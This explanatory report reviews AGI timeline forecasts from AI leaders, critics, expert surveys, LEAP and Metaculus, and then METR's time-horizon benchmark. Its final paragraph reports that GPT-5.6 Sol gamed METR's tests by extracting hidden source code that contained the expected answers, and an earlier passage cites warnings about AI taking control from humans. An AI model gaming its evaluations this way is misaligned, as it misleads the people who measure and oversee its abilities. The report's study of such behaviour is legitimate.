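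Hassabis's definition of AGI is unusually demanding. At Davos, he said it required every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill, and that current systems were "nowhere near" (transcribed by Marcus, 2026, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). In the interview where he gave a forecast of two to three years, he described AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*), which sounds looser. But he also proposed an "Einstein Test", which asks whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, so his standard has probably not dropped far. In April he had still listed continuous learning, memory over long tasks and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

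Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts a much easier milestone, a "minimal" AGI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can do. It would not have to come up with a new theory of physics. In September 2026 he still stood by the forecast he had held for years, a 50% chance by 2028, and said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

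Google's other leaders discuss recursive self-improvement (RSI) but give no date for its completion. On 14 October co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* contrasts this with the caution of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. In an interview with Kantrowitz later that month, in *Sundar Pichai*, he said, "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI", and described agents working alongside researchers on parts of model development. The two statements are compatible, since Brin was describing the start of the process and Pichai the distance to its end. However, Google DeepMind's safety report on the model they were discussing, Gemini 4 Argon, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, based on a survey of twelve senior staff, as the Russian technology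 site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast as missed.

### Researchers and writers outside the companies

Some of the shortest estimates in November 2026 came from people who want AI development to slow down. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, and until 2026 he led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In three lectures that month, he argued that AI systems pose a high risk of taking control from humans within three years, and some risk of doing so within six to twelve months (Christiano, 2026, *One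 of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He said that no quantitative model or comparable past event can settle the probability, so any number is a subjective opinion.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records his two main reasons: AI had recently performed far better than he expected on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and a METR report had found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Christiano said the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

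Patel had been one of the better-informed doubters. In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that he had moved his forecasts to later dates after spending more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that companies were paying to train models in individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and argued that this made little sense if they were close to an AI that could learn as people do. By November 2026 he was predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Faster AI research could shorten the wait until someone finds out how to make models learn on the job, although it does not itself give them that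 ability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of these revisions were overdue, because METR had confirmed what the companies were already reporting about themselves. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. He also warned that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only possible.

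Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, gives a wider range than most. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in a sense, but gets confused and loses track of its situation. Progress could slow because there are fewer examples of top-level human work to learn from, because models cannot learn continuously, or because computing power runs short, which he expects around 2028. He calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model, since nobody has seen what happens when research talent far exceeds the computing power available for experiments.

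Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, uses the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade. That definition is so demanding that he could be right even if AI were doing nearly all office work by 2029. His forecast does contradict Patel's, which covers every field. Marcus has underestimated AI in mathematics before. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent results in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

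Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text lacks a working model of how the physical world behaves. After leaving Meta, he founded a company to build AI that has such a model. He also disputes Amodei's forecast of mass job losses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

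Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts it would have the sudden effects people expect. He argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the disagreement between these groups concerns how well performance on tidy, checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls this one of the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. It describes attempts to measure it by letting AI managers run a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

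### What insiders know

Company leaders see models before the public does. Brin said that by the time viewers watched his October conversation, Google would already be a couple of models ahead. Leaders also decide how much money and computing power go to a project, so OpenAI's March 2028 goal is good evidence of what the company will attempt, but weaker evidence that it will succeed.

There is some evidence that the leaders' colleagues share these expectations. According to Hindustan Times, most of the AI researchers whom the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed for an October 2026 report, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. The same month, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads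 the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that many people at the leading companies expect something like *AI 2027*, though opinion inside them is divided. The leaders are therefore unlikely to have made up their short dates for outsiders.

Someone who has used a company's next two unreleased models knows a good deal about the coming year but must guess about 2030 much as outsiders do. Consistent with this, Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. Most other groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

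### The charge of self-interest

Company leaders benefit when people believe that powerful AI is near. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Three weeks earlier, Alphabet had told investors to expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). OpenAI's plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing makes little sense unless its models become far more valuable. Leaders may also choose their words for effect. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

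A company can also make a milestone look closer by redefining it. At Davos, the interviewer told Hassabis that Altman considered AGI "underdefined" and wished everyone would agree that the industry had already passed it. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term". He has a commercial interest too, but the strict definition made his own company's products look further from AGI.

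A company's spending is harder to fake than what its leader says in an interview. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if he expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei answered that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending. This is a sensible reason, but it also means Anthropic was not risking the whole company on his most optimistic date.

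Self-interest does not explain well where these beliefs came from. In an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby points out that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety before they founded DeepMind in 2010, and that fears about powerful AI dominated the discussions that led to OpenAI. These founders believed in powerful AI before they had anything to sell. But people who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it, so the leaders of AI companies, however sincere, were likely to be an unrepresentative group who expected it early.

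Commercial interest also doesn't explain the short dates given by the industry's critics. Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, according to Web Directions' *AI 2027*. Alex Turner, who has left Google DeepMind, thinks superintelligence could be twelve to eighteen months away and gives a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Christiano wants the companies to slow down, which would probably cost them money. Amodei himself has called for laws to control the pace of development, most recently in an essay that Mowshowitz covers in *AI #197*.

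Critics have interests of their own, since a frightening date brings attention and sometimes funding, but if that were their main motive, they would have little reason to move a date further away. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo did so around the end of 2025, when he told people to expect the main milestones around 2030. His group brought its dates forward again after METR's report. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a similar swing across the field, with shorter estimates in early 2025, more doubt later that year and shorter estimates again in 2026. Commercial incentives did not reverse twice in that time, so new evidence is a better explanation, perhaps along with changes of mood. The same test should apply to people who expect later dates, including LeCun, whose company depends on language models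 being insufficient.

The critics' agreement with the companies is weaker support than it looks, because Kokotajlo, Turner and Christiano all once worked at the companies they now warn about. Several of the November revisions also relied on the same METR report, so they should count largely as one piece of evidence. If that report overstated the acceleration at Anthropic, several forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

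The press adds a further bias by favoring precise, alarming years, which make better headlines than "pretty far". Hassabis's estimate of two to three years meant 2028 or 2029, but Tom's Guide put only 2028 in its headline. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the most quotable predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. That poor record is weak evidence about the accuracy of researchers whom reporters seldom ask.

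## Surveys of experts, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Surveys put the same question, with the same definition, to a large number of people, most of whom reporters would not quote. This avoids the press's preference for alarming dates. But the dates depend on who replies, on small differences in wording and on how the organisers combine the replies. Recent medians for something like human-level AI range from 2032 to 2098.

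### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

Polls on this subject go back to the early 1970s, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long computers would take to show adult human intelligence. Almost none said ten years or less. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

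The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted a larger and more varied sample for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to about 550 people and received 170 answers. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with particular groups. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", using the less demanding definition of a machine able to do most human professions. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

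The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence eventually, but not a sudden takeoff.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
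| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, were the most willing to reply and gave the earliest date. They supplied 42% of the answers and pulled the overall median down to 2040, although no other group gave a date before 2048. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects to this skew and points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts.

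The choice of average made an even larger difference. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pushed the mean of their 50% dates to 2081, while the median was 2040. The respondents were also unsure how anyone would build such a machine. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science, ahead of the two approaches that today's models came from, neural networks (40%) and large datasets (36%).

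### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the organisers contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. Grace and colleagues extended the 2023 round to authors at six leading conferences and journals, and about four times as many people took part as the year before.

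| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached the public. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, put it another five years earlier. That round was published in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered, and their answers predate most of the progress in agents. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. The organisers think the sample probably includes too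 few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

Each of these dates comes from averaging the respondents' probabilities, not from taking the median respondent's answer. Each researcher gives three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within sixty. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to these points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and can stretch far into the future. They then average the curves' probabilities for each year, and the survey's date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Someone who expects HLMI in three centuries therefore lowers the average for every year before that, whereas a median of dates would treat that answer the same as any other late one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI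 timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the chance that HLMI would arrive within each. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year gap between the 2022 and 2023 results. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, which produced the 2047 forecast. Opinion also shifted between the surveys, since even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both groups combined gave in 2022.

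Averaging also hides the disagreement among researchers, whose individual forecasts range from a few years to centuries. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked them how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

The strangest result in the series is the gap between the forecasts for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116), and a similar gap appears in all four rounds. In 2023, one random group of 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and another of 774 answered the question on full automation, so differences between the groups cannot explain the gap.

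Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years apart. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from people who doubt that machines will take over the last few occupations this century, but this doesn't explain all of it. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the HLMI group gave even odds that machines would do every task, AI research included, by 2047. Part of this difference comes from the fixed periods in the question about AI researchers, which tend to produce later dates. The rest suggests that people become more cautious when they think about a job instead of a task.

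Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, so people asked the other question may have allowed for wars and collapses. Some people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, even though the instructions said to consider only feasibility.

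The earlier questions look like the best explanation. Respondents first gave dates for four particular occupations and then had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they came to the general question with a hard case in mind. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first and could answer about "every task" without picturing any of them. Concrete examples do not necessarily improve a forecast, however. The hard cases that respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

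Neither date should be quoted alone as "what AI researchers expect." The change between rounds is more informative, since the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Each round of the AI Impacts survey uses a new sample, so a change in the predicted date may partly reflect a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper for the project (LEAP), describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public. The experts at launch were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to the institute. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters,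 people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events.

The panel gave its AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against how people performed in 2025.
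- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

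These dates are conditional, and headlines that give 2050 as the experts' median omit the condition. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. Their unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or in the late 2050s if the probability rises evenly. The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% chance by 2047. These estimates are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

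The panelists gave a later date for AGI than the researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 gave for HLMI, even though they had seen sixteen more months of rapid progress and this AGI is in most respects an easier target. It needs no robots, and it is allowed to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost several times as much as a person. The later date may be partly because the institute's definition requires people to consider every occupation in turn, which is close to the wording that makes AI Impacts' respondents so cautious. The definition also makes the date depend on what a majority of panelists will agree to.

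### Vote shares and probabilities

A question like "how fast has AI progressed?" has no official answer against which to score forecasts, so LEAP asks forecasters to predict what the panelists will say later. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer on its own. The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

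The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported this as the average expert seeing "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but critics objected that the figure was a predicted vote share rather than a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Two panelists could both answer 23% and mean different things. Ben is sure that opinion in 2030 will divide, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate". Carla thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Ben therefore sees almost no chance that the panel as a whole will judge progress to have been rapid, while Carla sees a 23% chance. The published figure does not distinguish between these views. Carla could also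 have answered zero, because the question did not say whether to give her average expectation or the single most likely outcome.

The blogger titotal published a full analysis of the error, and by December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and an announcement of it. According to the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction matters because people had compared the "23% chance" directly with company leaders' probability estimates.

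The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast to serve as a minimum. In it, AI does about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load the dishwasher. A panelist who expected less than that had no way to say so. One of the report's contributors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people had thought the slow scenario was already reality. The Forecasting Research Institute now also uses the scenarios in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* to ask panelists what would follow if progress turned out to be slow or rapid, which avoids the problem.

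The 2026 AGI question is better designed because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which is a definite event. Ben and Carla would give different answers to it. The result could still be delayed, because experts may argue for years about whether a system qualifies. The institute also planned to run the panel for three years, so unless it is extended, there will be no panelists to vote in 2050 and nobody will be able to reward the people who got the date right.

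Question wording had already affected answers in one of the institute's 2023 surveys. The median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can give a probability distribution for a future event and revise it at any time, and the site combines these into a community forecast. It has had two questions about AGI since 2020. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces its text, which includes the hope that users can narrow the very wide ranges found in expert surveys.

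The more demanding question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to meet four conditions. In the copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, the first condition is a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send text, images and audio and do their best to identify the machine. The system must also answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems and have general robotic abilities.

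In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. By the time 1,499 people had made forecasts, Metaculus showed a median of April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. The median later moved further out. On the question as Metaculus user Anthony (2020) set it, the median at the end of October 2025 was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. This is the latest value available for this report, and it predates the results in mathematics and AI research that led several prominent forecasters to move their dates earlier in the autumn.

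In October 2025, even forecasters on a platform known for early dates gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive after 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

80,000 Hours argues that the criteria are too strict for predicting when AI will do office work or research, because robotics lags behind. It also considers them too loose, since a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. Meeting them would therefore not mean that AI could do most remote jobs, let alone start an intelligence explosion.

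### Who replies, and what they know

Most people invited to take a survey about AI don't respond, and those with strong views may be more willing to. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing the people who replied with everyone they had invited, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This check only covers traits the organisers can look up, such as where someone works, so it cannot show whether people who think AGI is near were keener to take part. The response rates in Müller and Bostrom's poll suggest that they may be. Forecasts also varied with background in the 2023 survey, where researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else.

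Unlike a survey, which invites a chosen group, Metaculus is open to anyone. Its AGI question attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that this accounts for some of the platform's early dates.

Knowing the field and being good at forecasting are separate skills. An experienced AI researcher may never have had to make a probability forecast and later check it against the outcome. Superforecasters have done that hundreds of times, but mostly on elections, wars and economic figures that become known within a year or two. Neither skill has shown a clear advantage so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

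Short-term accuracy may not reveal much about AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected AGI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that they had predicted the year's progress about equally well. The two groups had similar expectations for that year despite disagreeing about what would follow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but their performance on less conventional ones remains unclear. Neither people nor AI systems have a track record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead.

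In LEAP's first results, most of the disagreement was among experts in the same profession. The institute compared its four kinds of expert in pairs across many questions and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. These results cast doubt on a popular explanation for the disagreement, that economists are sceptics and people in the industry are believers.

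### How quickly they change their minds

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round since 2016, a sign that researchers have been reacting too slowly to new evidence. If forecasters take account of everything they know, their next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier, because if they expected next year's evidence to move it earlier, they should already have moved it. But there have been only four rounds, and most of the change came with a single surprise, the success of chatbots in 2022 and 2023.

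Models had also outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations on the benchmark questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd found the same for most of the forecasts he checked. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as its experts did. Where the two groups disagreed in the panel's first waves, the superforecasters had usually predicted less progress, but by the eighth wave their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts'.

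The median date on Metaculus moved earlier by decades, then later by a few years during 2025, when some people thought progress was slowing. Movement in both directions is encouraging because it shows that users were not drifting steadily one way, although it does not show that the median is right. Metaculus can also update every day, which is an advantage over a survey that takes almost two years to appear.

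### Why the medians differ by decades

| Source | Answers from | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | March 2026 | one system passes four tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
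| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Differences in definition explain some of this spread, but not the order of the dates. HLMI is a harder standard than LEAP's version of AGI, yet its forecast date is earlier. The Metaculus question has the earliest date, even though it requires robotic skill, which LEAP's definition leaves out.

Groups of similar skill that forecast AGI under the same Metaculus definition can still differ by almost two decades because of when they answer and how closely they follow the field. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave roughly 28% by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and the 2022 group knew less about AI and had already been wrong about how fast training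 computation would grow.

LEAP's experts forecast later dates than AI Impacts' researchers, probably because of the question wording or who chose to take part. The date of the answers cannot explain the gap, because the LEAP panel answered more recently. The mix of professions is also an unlikely reason if the panel's economists and computer scientists mostly agree. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing alone can shift a date by ten to fifteen years within one definition, which would be enough to close the gap or double it.

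Although their medians differ, these sources all give a substantial probability to arrival in the 2030s, and none gives certainty of arrival by 2045. Their forecasts have generally moved toward earlier dates since 2020. Sarma and colleagues think this shift is stronger evidence because independent methods share it. The methods do differ, but the respondents all watched the same chatbots improve and read many of the same forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

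A small poll from October 2026 may indicate how far opinion has moved since the larger surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these researchers, 22.3% said such AI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The sample is too small to replace one of 1,580, and the definition is much looser than that of HLMI. In the same poll, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Because some respondents believe AGI already exists, part of the disagreement about its date is now about what existing models can do.

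## Measured capability trends and what extending them implies

Researchers can also give successive AI models the same kind of test, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. Forecasters most often extend METR's line. Even Witkin's hostile review, *Against the METR graph*, notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

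### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by task length, meaning the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Its tasks range from a few seconds to more than sixteen hours and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

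METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary mean. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.

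METR's curve gives the predicted chance of success on a task as 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. At t = h this is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.85, and the curve predicts success on 36% of 32-hour tasks.

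A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

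### The doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

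Version 1.1 of the test enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR gives these doubling times for both versions:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Yearly growth in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is a weak test of the new task suite because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The second row covers mostly the same models in both versions, yet the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. In version 1.1, the uncertainty range for that row's doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

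The choice of tasks also affects the shape of the trend line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. The continued rise since then is harder to discount for this reason.

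### The ceiling of the test

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. It had few for Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also begin to matter when a model can solve nearly all the tasks in a suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

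Mythos Preview scored above sixteen hours, and METR warns that measurements beyond that length are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take sixteen hours or more. The lengths of the longer tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test has a ceiling only at 50% success. At 80% success, the measurement was still well below the test's limit, which makes the 80% figure the better starting point for an extrapolation.

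METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR discards the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

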